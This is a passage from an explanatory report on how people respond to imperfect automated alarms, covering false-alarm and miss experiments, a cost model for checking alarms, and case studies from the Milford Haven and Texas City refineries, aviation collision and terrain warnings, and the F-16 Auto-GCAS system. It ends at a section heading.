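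False alarms hurt pilots' performance most when they were inspecting a target. Pilots with the miss-prone or perfect aid looked at the gauges about four seconds after an alert. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, almost as long as unaided pilots took to look after a failure began. After looking, the false-alarm group took roughly seven seconds longer to respond than the perfect-aid group, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to checking whether the alert was true. Failures lasted only 30 seconds, and the false-alarm group caught 42% of them, compared with 58% for the miss-prone group and 92% for pilots with no aid.

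These percentages come from small groups and a handful of failures per pilot. The evidence that false alarms affected reliance is also weaker than the evidence that they affected compliance. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent nearly as much time on the search window as those with the perfect aid, and some of their gauge-watching was justified because their aid missed one failure.

### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

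Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations for why people still watch a gauge when the alarm's silence reliably means that nothing is wrong. One is that the aid prone to false alarms interrupted people often. It sounded in 72 of 80 trials, and each alert pulled attention from the joystick task. People may also notice false alarms more than misses, because a false alarm is loud and soon proves wrong. After many false alarms, they may decide that the whole device is faulty and distrust its silence as well as its alarms.

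Operators might also look at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because responses became slower, but responses might have been even slower without the early look. An alarm came in nine trials out of ten and nearly half of the alarms were false, so preparing for the next one could be a sensible use of attention.

Wiczorek and colleagues designed an experiment in which false alarms and misses were equally easy to notice. Sixty students searched blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3. Before each image, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", so they got an explicit signal in both cases. After answering, they learned whether they were correct. The researchers varied the accuracy of one cue colour while holding the other at 90%.

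Changing the accuracy of the green cue between 75% and 95% had no significant effect on compliance with the red one. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, students did not rely on the green cue, even though it was still right 90% of the time. This result can't easily be explained by false alarms being more visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to alarms regardless of the display, or may fear causing a miss and so stop relying on a device at any sign of trouble.

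In other experiments, false alarms and misses had separate effects. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation with 88 participants in a flight simulation, compared aids that were 60% and 90% reliable. Reliability affected compliance only when the errors were mostly false alarms, and reliance only when they were mostly misses. Schuler had 125 people track a target while looking for threats in images, and they also adapted to alarms and silences independently. They received feedback on every trial, which may have helped them learn to do this.

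In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task while an alert warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less but tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because misses have serious consequences.

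### The 2026 drone experiment

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, studied the same question with 68 participants who monitored a simulated drone with the help of a collision avoidance aid. The aid's errors were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses. The researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable, as in the experiment with coloured cues.

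Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one. This confirms the basic pattern that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. Trust ratings, however, fell by similar amounts for both aids. A single trust score would therefore not have shown which behaviour had declined, which may be one reason trust ratings predict dependence so poorly.

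Jackson and colleagues report that reliance was higher with false alarms than with misses, but it could still have been lower than with a perfect aid, so the result does not show whether false alarms also reduce reliance. The students with the difficult gauge showed both patterns. They agreed with silence more often when the aid was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses, but they tracked worse than students with the perfect aid.

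These studies give fairly strong evidence that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. False alarms also reduce reliance in some tasks but not others, and nobody has yet identified the conditions that produce this effect.

Distrust can also spread between devices. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, a thesis on people monitoring two drones, Jackson (2026) found that an unreliable drone made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. Some operators with good reason to distrust one alarm on a panel may therefore wrongly distrust the alarm beside it.

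### The 70% estimate

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time before it helps. They gathered 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few extreme cases scored 2 or −2. They fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability, and it crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Reliability explained 41% of the variance in their model, according to Schuler.

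Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the FAA using effect sizes, which express the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. Effect sizes are a better measure than statistical significance because significance depends on how many people took part, so a large study can score 1 for a trivial benefit. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a break-even point of 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

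Even that interval overstates the evidence for a single threshold. All nine comparisons in which the aid made performance worse came from two studies by the same research group, the 2006 unmanned-aircraft experiment and the one with the difficult gauge. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no break-even point to estimate, because none of the others found that an aid did harm. One of those other studies found that an aid with 67% reliability improved visual search by about three standard deviations.

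In the two studies that found harm, people did several tasks at once, while in most of the studies that found large benefits they did only one. The threshold may therefore reflect workload as much as reliability. It should also depend on how well people do without help, since an aid that is right 65% of the time can help someone who is right 50% of the time more than someone who is right 90% of the time.

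A single reliability figure also does not distinguish false alarms from missed events. Both imperfect aids in the difficult-gauge study were 60% reliable, but only the one prone to false alarms made students significantly worse at detecting failures than they were unaided. The share of alarms that are true does not give designers a ready threshold either, because Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between that share and the benefit of an aid.

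Whether an aid passes can depend on how researchers count the times it correctly gives no alert. Rein and colleagues assessed a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft for air traffic controllers. Its accuracy was above their break-even point when they counted all of these times and below it when they counted none. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning about poor aids in busy jobs, but it cannot serve as a standard for approving an aid.

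### When to check an alarm

Many experiments let people only follow an alarm or ignore it, but at work they can often verify it as well.

Let p be the share of alarms that are true, F the loss from acting needlessly, M the loss from ignoring a true alarm and c the loss from making a check. An operator who acts on every alarm loses an average of (1 − p)F per alarm from needless action, and one who ignores every alarm loses an average of pM. An operator who checks every alarm loses c each time, assuming that the check always gives the right answer and the delay does no harm. Checking gives the smallest average loss when c is below both (1 − p)F and pM.

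For the example device, p is 0.16. If F is 50 and M is 1,000, acting on every alarm costs an average of 0.84 × 50 = 42 per alarm, and ignoring every alarm costs an average of 0.16 × 1,000 = 160. A check that costs 5 is worthwhile. If the check costs 60, the operator should act without checking, even though 84% of the alarms are false.

| Alarms that are true | Average cost of acting | Average cost of ignoring | Best choice if a check costs 5 | Best choice if a check costs 60 |
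|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 49.9 | 3 | Ignore | Ignore |
| 4% | 48 | 40 | Check | Ignore |
| 16% | 42 | 160 | Check | Act |
| 56% | 22 | 560 | Check | Act |
| 95% | 2.5 | 950 | Act | Act |

With these costs, a check that costs 5 is the best choice when between 0.5% and 90% of alarms are true. A check that costs more than about 48 is never worthwhile, because one of the alternatives, acting on the alarm or ignoring it, always costs less.

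The same reasoning applies to silence. The example device misses an event about once in 1,900 periods, so the average loss from relying on its silence is 1,000/1,900, or about 0.5 per period. Checking the gauge in every silent period would be wasteful, because each check carries a loss of 5.

Checks can also be wrong. If a check that costs 5 misses a quarter of the true alarms, it adds 0.16 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 40 to the average cost. The total is then 45, slightly more than the cost of acting on every alarm without checking.

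### What people do when they can check

Schuler combined earlier studies and found that when a larger share of alarms were true, people checked less and more often complied without checking. They responded the same way when silences were more reliable. The reliability of silences appeared to affect checking more than the reliability of alarms did (slopes of −0.90 and −0.52), though the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

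Gérard and Manzey had similarly reported in 2010 that small changes in how often silence was correct produced large changes in behaviour. This response can be rational. With the penalties used above, a rise of one percentage point in the share of silences that are wrong adds 10 to the average penalty for relying on the device, while the same rise in the share of alarms that are false adds only 0.5 to the penalty for acting on them.

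Manzey and colleagues simulated a chemical plant's control room in four experiments, published in 2014, to study how people check alarms. Schuler reports that the alarm's sensitivity and threshold stayed the same, while the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. Those figures imply that the researchers varied the base rate of real events from about 5% to about 82%.

When few alarms were true and participants had no way to check them, they ignored many, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was valid, even when checking took more effort. Some of the cry-wolf effect in other experiments may therefore occur because participants cannot check alarms, which they could do at work.

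The effect returned when the other task became more demanding. Checking takes a busy operator's time away from other work, so a higher workload raises c even if the gauge is as easy to read as before. In an alarm flood, when one fault sets off dozens of alarms, the operator may be unable to check them all.

When operators are too busy to check an alarm, whether they should act on it or ignore it depends on how often it is true and how much harm each kind of error does. If needless action and an ignored event are equally harmful, ignoring the alarm does less harm on average when it is true less than half the time. If an ignored event is 20 times as harmful, ignoring the alarm does less harm only when it is true less than about 5% of the time, so operators should act on one that is true 16% of the time.

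## Alarms and faulty readings in industrial control rooms

Operators may also leave alarms unanswered because there are too many to deal with, even when nearly all of them are true. An investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's safety regulator, found that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on in the last 11 minutes before an explosion there on 24 July 1994.

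### How one fault becomes hundreds of alarms

An electrical storm that morning had disturbed several of the refinery's units. For hours afterwards, liquid flowed into a distillation vessel but could not leave, because the outlet valve was shut even though the control system showed it as open. Liquid eventually overfilled a drum on the line to the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off waste gas, and the line broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, causing minor injuries to 26 people.

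A shut valve can disturb several measurements, each of which may have its own alarms. Engineers often set two limits on one measurement, "high" and "high-high", and a reading that hovers around a limit can trigger the same alarm repeatedly. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives a small example from another refinery. Liquid escaping into a sewer set off four alarms in about two minutes, because two points along the sewer each had a high and a high-high alarm. All four alarms were correct, but the last three gave operators little new information.

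At Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, which left each of them less than 5 seconds per alarm even if they divided the list perfectly. Suppose reading an alarm, working out what it means and acting on it takes 30 seconds, which is optimistic. The operators could then deal with 44 alarms, leaving 231. If a single alarm pointed to the cause and they took the alarms in no particular order, they would have a 16% chance of reaching it. That chance would be the same if every alarm were true. Better sensors can resolve operators' well-founded doubt about false alarms, but not this shortage of time.

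HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises their attempts to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and the displays, which gave no overview of the process. CSB later added that the control system did not compare how much material was entering and leaving the unit, and that the operators did not know how to do this themselves. With fewer alarms, they would have had more time to find the blocked outlet, but they would still have had to piece the evidence together from separate screens. The accident therefore can't show how much of the failure the alarms alone caused.

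### A believable reading at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones, and they filled it until it overflowed. They judged the level from a transmitter that covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. The tower had two high-level alarms. The first took its signal from the transmitter and sounded at a reading of 72%. The second was an independent switch set at 7.9 feet, equivalent to a reading of about 78%.

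CSB worked out afterwards how much liquid had really been in the tower.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of filling by the night shift | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The reading fell while the level rose because of how the transmitter worked. According to Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020) in *Texas City Refinery explosion*, it was a displacer type, which measures the lift that liquid gives to a submerged body. The lift depends on how much of the body is submerged and on the liquid's density. Once the body is completely submerged, adding liquid has no further effect, but heating the liquid makes it less dense and reduces the lift. From then on the transmitter was in effect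 measuring density. Its calibration also did not match the liquid in the tower. The settings came from data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

The control board operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the falling reading looked right to him. He also believed the startup was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range, but the transmitter gave readings below 100% even when it was far under the surface.

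### One alarm always on, another always silent

The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed active until the explosion. Over 19 startups, the liquid level in the tower had passed this alarm's limit 65 times and spent more than 50 hours above it. Crews overfilled the tower deliberately because losing the liquid at the bottom could cut the flow to a furnace and damage it. The alarm correctly indicated a high level every time, but because it also sounded in ordinary startups, operators could not tell from it that this one was going wrong.

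The second alarm never sounded, and CSB found that the board operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. This is reliance in the narrow sense of the word. The alarm's limit corresponded to a transmitter reading of about 78%, and the transmitter had read more than that from the night shift until about 1 p.m. If both instruments had been working, the alarm would have been active all morning, so at least one of them had to be faulty. The operators could not draw this conclusion because they did not know the alarm's limit, which did not appear in the startup procedure, the control system's data or their training materials.

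A third instrument misled the crew at the end. At 1:14 p.m. the pressure in the tower jumped and its relief valves opened, sending liquid into a disposal drum. The board operator began looking for the cause and announced over the radio that the drum's high-level alarm had not sounded. The crew again concluded that trapped gas or a lack of returning liquid at the top of the tower was raising the pressure. The drum alarm registered at 1:20:04 p.m., along with hundreds of others, as the vapour exploded. Investigators later found corrosion and a hole in the alarm's float.

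### Why nobody caught the error

The operators had few ways to verify the level. A sight glass, a window through which an operator outside could have seen the liquid, had been too dirty to use for several years. The best remaining check was a material balance, which compares what enters a unit with what leaves it.

About 20,000 barrels a day were flowing into the tower. A faulty meter showed about 4,100 flowing out, although the outlet valve was shut. Even if that reading had been correct, the level would have risen by about 15 feet every half hour, three times the range the transmitter could measure. But the control system showed inflow and outflow on different screens, and the procedure did not tell operators to compare them. The board operator also thought the night shift had filled only the tower, and believed liquid was moving into the pipes and heat exchangers, which were already full.

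He had little time or energy to work this out. BP estimated that running his three units normally took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and he was also handling a startup. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. CSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the accident.

Other operations staff at the refinery had reported that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair until after the startup. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the alarms because there was no time, then initialled the procedure to indicate that the tests were complete. Those running the startup did not know that the reading was wrong, and training them to calibrate their trust would have achieved little unless someone also told them.

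### Limits on the number of alarms

Three documents set the usual targets for alarm systems. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body based in Britain. ISA-18.2 is the American standard from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682 is the international standard developed from it. They broadly agree on the following figures per operator.

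| Measure | Target or definition |
|---|---|
| Average rate that is very likely to be acceptable | About 6 alarms an hour |
| Highest average rate that is manageable | About 12 alarms an hour |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in flood | Less than 1% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

EEMUA 191 also has a scale for the number of alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. Fewer than 10 should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 will probably make the operator stop using the alarm system. Milford Haven's rate comes to 125 alarms per operator in 10 minutes.

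The proportion of alarms given each priority matters most in a flood. If 5% of the 275 alarms had been high priority, two operators could have dealt with those alarms, about 14 in total, in three and a half minutes at 30 seconds each. This assumes that engineers assign priorities well and that the flood contains the usual mix, but a serious upset may trigger a higher proportion of high-priority alarms than usual.

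A plant can meet all of these targets and still be dangerous, partly because an alarm that fails to sound lowers the alarm count. At Texas City, the flood of alarms came only with the explosion itself, and the most important alarm in the hours before it did not sound.

### Rationalisation

Rationalisation is the review used to decide which alarms a plant should have. For each alarm, a team of operators and engineers writes down what could cause it, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. The IChemE (Institution of Chemical Engineers) summary of Milford Haven similarly recommends documenting the operator's response to each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what one board operator can monitor.

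If an alarm requires no action from the operator, the team deletes it and moves the information to a log or an ordinary display. If an alarm is useful only in some conditions, the team can suppress it in the others. For example, a low-flow alarm downstream of a pump is pointless when an operator has just stopped the pump. The team prioritizes the remaining alarms by how serious the consequence is and how soon the operator must act.

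The first Texas City alarm shows why this takes judgement. The alarm occurs because more liquid is entering the tower than leaving it, and if this continues, the tower will overflow through the relief valves. The operator should open the outlet or stop the feed. At that day's feed rate, with nothing leaving, a cold tower would take about four hours to fill from the alarm's limit to the top, but heating expands the liquid and shortens this time.

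The team would then notice that the alarm sounds in almost every startup. Suppressing it during startups would greatly reduce the number of alarms, but it would also remove the warning when the tower is most likely to overfill. The team would do better to change how crews fill the tower, so that the alarm again signals something unusual, or to add a separate, regularly tested alarm higher up with an instruction to stop the feed. Suppression carries a similar risk in an alarm flood, because software that hides the expected effects of one fault may also hide an alarm from a second fault that looks the same.

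Plants often judge alarm rationalisation by comparing alarm rates before and after, which is a weak design because deleting alarms lowers the rate even if operators respond no better. A plant that begins its review after an unusually bad year would probably see fewer alarms the next year anyway. Explosions are too rare for a single plant to compare their rates before and after. A stronger test would put experienced crews through the same simulated faults with the old and new alarms, in varied order, and record whether they found the cause and how long they took. Even without such a test, there is a strong case for deleting alarms that need no action, since they take up operators' time. Suppressing alarms needs more evidence because it can hide information the operator needs.

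Machine-learning tools that group alarms and suggest a likely cause need the same kind of test, with professional operators and both kinds of failure. In an alarm flood like Milford Haven's, a tool that narrowed 275 alarms to five possible causes could make it feasible again for operators to check the cause, provided the true one was among the five. Texas City had no alarm flood, and a tool that treated the level reading as correct would have repeated the operator's mistake. To catch the error, it would have had to compare the reading with other measurements. A simple material balance on the operator's screen could have done that, even with the faulty outflow meter. CSB notes that the UK regulator had recommended such displays, where appropriate, in 1997 after investigating Milford Haven.

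## Collision and terrain warnings in aviation

A pilot instructed to climb away from another aircraft has about half a minute at most to respond, whereas the operators at Texas City had all morning to question a wrong reading. The other pilot may also be acting on a matching instruction. Both facts make the case for complying at once much stronger, although European radar data show that pilots often do not.

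### How a resolution advisory works

TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on most airliners, can issue resolution advisories to climb, descend or level off, but never to turn. The system cannot measure bearing precisely enough to determine which way the other aircraft is travelling, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a collision near Washington.

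When both aircraft carry the system, the units coordinate by radio so that if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend. The usual target is 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If both crews hold that rate for 20 seconds, they add about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. If the crew told to descend climbs at the same rate as the other aircraft instead, they add none.

Delay also reduces how far a crew can move the aircraft in time. With 25 seconds' warning, a crew that responds after 5 seconds can move it about 500 feet, while one that responds after 12 seconds can move it only about 325.

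### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, one crew member said TCAS was calling for a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, even when TCAS called for a faster climb eight seconds before impact. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

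The controller's radar did not show him the TCAS advisories, so he did not know that the Boeing was descending too. The Tupolev's crew had no good way to decide whether the controller or TCAS was better informed. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. They would have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. Ignoring it might also have worked if both crews had done so, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended.

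The Tupolev's crew received opposite instructions from the controller and the collision avoidance system, and had no clear rule about which to follow. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, found that the regulations on collision avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory, according to a list of causes reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network. It also found that the air navigation company, Skyguide, had for years tolerated having one controller work alone at night while the other rested. Skyguide received the widest criticism, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the accident mainly as a case of pilots distrusting automation.

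Regulators have since decided that pilots should follow a resolution advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, a rule that Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation restates in *Resolution advisories* (2025). Each pilot's safety depends on the other pilot following the rule too.

### How often pilots comply

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, used a year of radar recordings covering nine million flight hours to check how pilots respond to collision avoidance advisories. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that pilots correctly followed only 38% of the advisories. In 58% of cases, they flew in the opposite direction or did not follow the advisory. Opposite responses alone made up 34%, according to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from IFALPA and IFATCA, the international federations of pilots and controllers.

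*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* bases these figures on 1,176 advisories that lasted more than 8 seconds. Eight seconds is short for a large change in vertical speed. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, for example, an advisory might call for a descent at 1,500. The standard response allows the pilot 5 seconds to react and then assumes a gentle manoeuvre at a quarter of the force of gravity, which would take about 7 seconds to make that change. A pilot who responds exactly as the designers expect would still be short of the target at 8 seconds and would reach it at about 12.

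The share of correct responses improved markedly at 12 seconds, although pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. EUROCONTROL also added a second scoring method, which is more lenient when the pilot has to change vertical rate a lot. Airbus, citing the same study, gives less alarming figures. Crews responded but fell short of the target in 29.8% of cases, and did nothing, overreacted or went the wrong way in 11.5%, which leaves about 59% correct.

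Slow manoeuvres can't explain all of the non-compliance. FlightGlobal reports that in the study, compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30%, however long they lasted, and opposite reactions reached 22%. Airbus puts correct responses to these advisories at 33.7%. The rate depends on how responses are scored, but by every measure many pilots fail to do what the rule requires.

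Some pilots may have misunderstood TCAS instructions. Older versions used the phrase "adjust vertical speed", which was meant to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes an Airbus A319 whose pilot responded by climbing much faster. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off". Training is also uneven. The *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered advisories that pilots had not followed, found that crews practised rarer types of advisory, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

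Pilots may also have had reasons to doubt the advisory. The NTSB notes that TCAS often issues advisories when pilots are already keeping their distance by sight, because its logic does not allow for the smaller distances they use. An aircraft climbing quickly can also set one off when it is about to level out 1,000 feet below another. Radar data can't show whether a pilot saw the other aircraft and chose to ignore the advisory or manoeuvred the wrong way in surprise. Better training would help the surprised pilot, but the pilot who ignored the advisory may need one that takes the situation into account.

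EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its study was poorly suited to measuring the effect on safety directly. Its other studies, summarised in a bulletin for pilots (EUROCONTROL, 2022), found that poor responses would seriously degrade the protection TCAS provides. In 2025 the airline association IATA planned to add a measure of compliance to its shared flight-data programme so that airlines could monitor their own crews. Such monitoring would be more useful than a European average because an airline can ask a pilot what happened.

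### Controllers and the missing cry-wolf effect

Air traffic controllers have their own collision warning, the conflict alert, which flashes and sounds when software predicts that two aircraft will get too close. Laboratory experiments suggest that frequent false alerts would make controllers ignore true ones or respond late.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined whether controllers respond less reliably to true alerts where false alerts are more common. They used radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities that handle aircraft between airports to see whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how quickly the controller acted, and whether the aircraft lost their required separation. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher false-alert rates did not have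 more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation.

The likely reason is that controllers watch the same aircraft on radar and plan ahead, so they often acted before the alert sounded. Their main task is to look for the conflicts it is designed to detect, and they usually already know whether an alert matters. Students in alarm experiments often have another task to do, and may have only a hard-to-read gauge to check the alarm against.

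The study is reassuring about skilled people who have good evidence of their own, but it compared only five facilities, so it may have missed a weak or moderate relationship. It also could not show what would happen to a controller too busy to look ahead.

Other research suggests that most alerts do little to help controllers. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 44% of those near airports, and when they did act, they had done so before the alert 67% of the time. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are a nuisance. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives lower figures of 62% for aircraft en route and 44% near airports.

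The estimates probably differ because they count different things. If 44% of alerts need no response, and controllers have already dealt with 67% of the remaining 56%, then about 81% of all alerts are either unnecessary or late. The same calculation starting from 62% gives about 87%. An alert that comes after the controller has acted doesn't help, but it shows that the software recognises real conflicts, so it may damage trust less than an alert about two aircraft that were never going to meet.

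At the other extreme, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined a West African control centre where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. At that rate, controllers would have seen a true alert about once every five or six months. The findings from the five US facilities are weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

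### The tower alert at Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The tower's conflict alert had activated 26 seconds before the collision. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. The alert had been audible during 18 of his transmissions in the previous half hour, though many of these transmissions picked up the same alert continuing.

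The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter when the alert began. He responded about six seconds later by asking the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the Army helicopter pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. The helicopter's instructor replied that they had an aircraft in sight and would keep clear of it, and the controller approved.

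The NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably been looking at the wrong aircraft since the controller first pointed out the jet, about two minutes before the collision. The controller's question was not an independent check, because the answer came from the crew whose mistake had created the danger. Under FAA procedures, the controller should have issued a safety alert to both crews, giving the position of the other aircraft and, if feasible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB found that a standard alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision.

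There is no proof that earlier alerts had made the controller less responsive. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wilson (2026) calls desensitisation "a concern" but puts more weight on workload and on the controller's expectation that the helicopter would keep clear. Pilots had promised to keep clear, and had done so, many times before.

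The alert did not show the controller how serious the conflict was. Three algorithms detect different kinds of conflict, but all trigger the same sound and flashing letters. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts reflect severity, and an FAA manager testified that the software could use different colours or sounds. Such alerts could help a busy controller decide faster if the severity ratings were accurate.

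The jet's crew got a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact, but no instruction to manoeuvre. TCAS blocks these instructions, called resolution advisories, below about 900 feet on descent, and the jet was at 448 feet. The designers set this limit because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger needless advisories in landing aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the limit. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system with a lower limit, ACAS Xa, reduced the risk of this collision by more than 90%.

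A lower limit alone could bring back some false alarms. ACAS Xa also improves detection by using the positions and velocities that other aircraft broadcast. Earlier FAA studies found that it reduced total alerts by 65% and improved safety by 20%. No airline was using it when the NTSB reported.

### False terrain warnings from satellite interference

Terrain warning systems detect danger in two main ways. The older method uses a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground below, and warns if the aircraft is approaching the ground too fast. It cannot detect a cliff ahead. The newer look-ahead function compares the aircraft's altitude and its position, usually taken from satellites, with a stored map of the world's terrain.

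Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one. If the false signal shows the aircraft among mountains, or makes its satellite altitude fall to zero, the look-ahead function may issue a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising safely at 35,000 feet. Some receivers do not recover after leaving the affected area, so the false warning can come hours later. Spoofing can also prevent a real warning by showing the aircraft over flat country when there is a mountain ahead.

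The GPS Spoofing WorkGroup (2024), an industry group of pilots, engineers and other specialists, estimated in its final report that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. In June 2025 the EU's aviation regulator and the airlines' association reported that losses of satellite signal had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. These figures measure interference, and only some of the affected flights get a false terrain warning.

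Regulators and manufacturers have advised crews to find out where interference is likely, compare the satellite position with other navigation equipment, and report what they see. Some procedures also let crews switch off the look-ahead function while well above the terrain. The radio-altimeter warnings keep working, but crews lose the warning of high ground ahead until they remember to switch the function back on.

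The greater danger is that a pilot who has heard ten false "pull up" warnings in cruise may hesitate at the eleventh on a night approach near mountains. Telling crews that the warnings are "often false" would make this worse, because that is true on average but dangerously wrong near the ground. Crews need a rule that separates cruise from flight near the ground. At 35,000 feet on the barometric altimeter, which does not use satellites, an aircraft is above every mountain on Earth, so a terrain warning must be false. Lower down, the safe altitude depends on where the aircraft is, and a crew whose position data may be wrong can't use it to dismiss the warning. Unless they can clearly see that they are safe, they should climb.

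### A system that takes control

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16s in 2014. The system steers the aircraft automatically because fighter pilots who lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented may be unable to respond to a warning. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. When almost no time is left to avoid the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and hands control back. The pilot can override it.

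Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that interfered with their work. To keep needless interventions very rare, the designers accepted that the system might fail to prevent some collisions.

A system that recovers the aircraft automatically can avoid unnecessary interventions more easily than one that warns the pilot. A warning must come early enough for the pilot to hear it, understand it and move the controls, so it will also sound in many dives from which the pilot was about to recover. An automatic system doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait longer, and by then most of those pilots will have pulled up.

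Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues studied how F-16 pilots responded to Auto-GCAS. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) reports interviews from the first year of one project. The pilots generally trusted the system, though with some scepticism, and trusted it more after hearing that it had saved lives. They tended to blame faults on hardware. In *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), Lyons and colleagues found that novices trusted the system about as much as experienced pilots did, but showed more potential for complacency. This research used interviews and questionnaires, so it can't establish whether any pilots flew less carefully because they trusted the system.

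The Air Force had credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s by the early 2020s. There is little doubt about some of these cases, such as a 2016 recovery from a steep dive after the student pilot lost consciousness. Because pilots could learn of such rescues and also seldom experienced needless interventions, the interviews can't show which contributed more to their trust.

### When to act before checking

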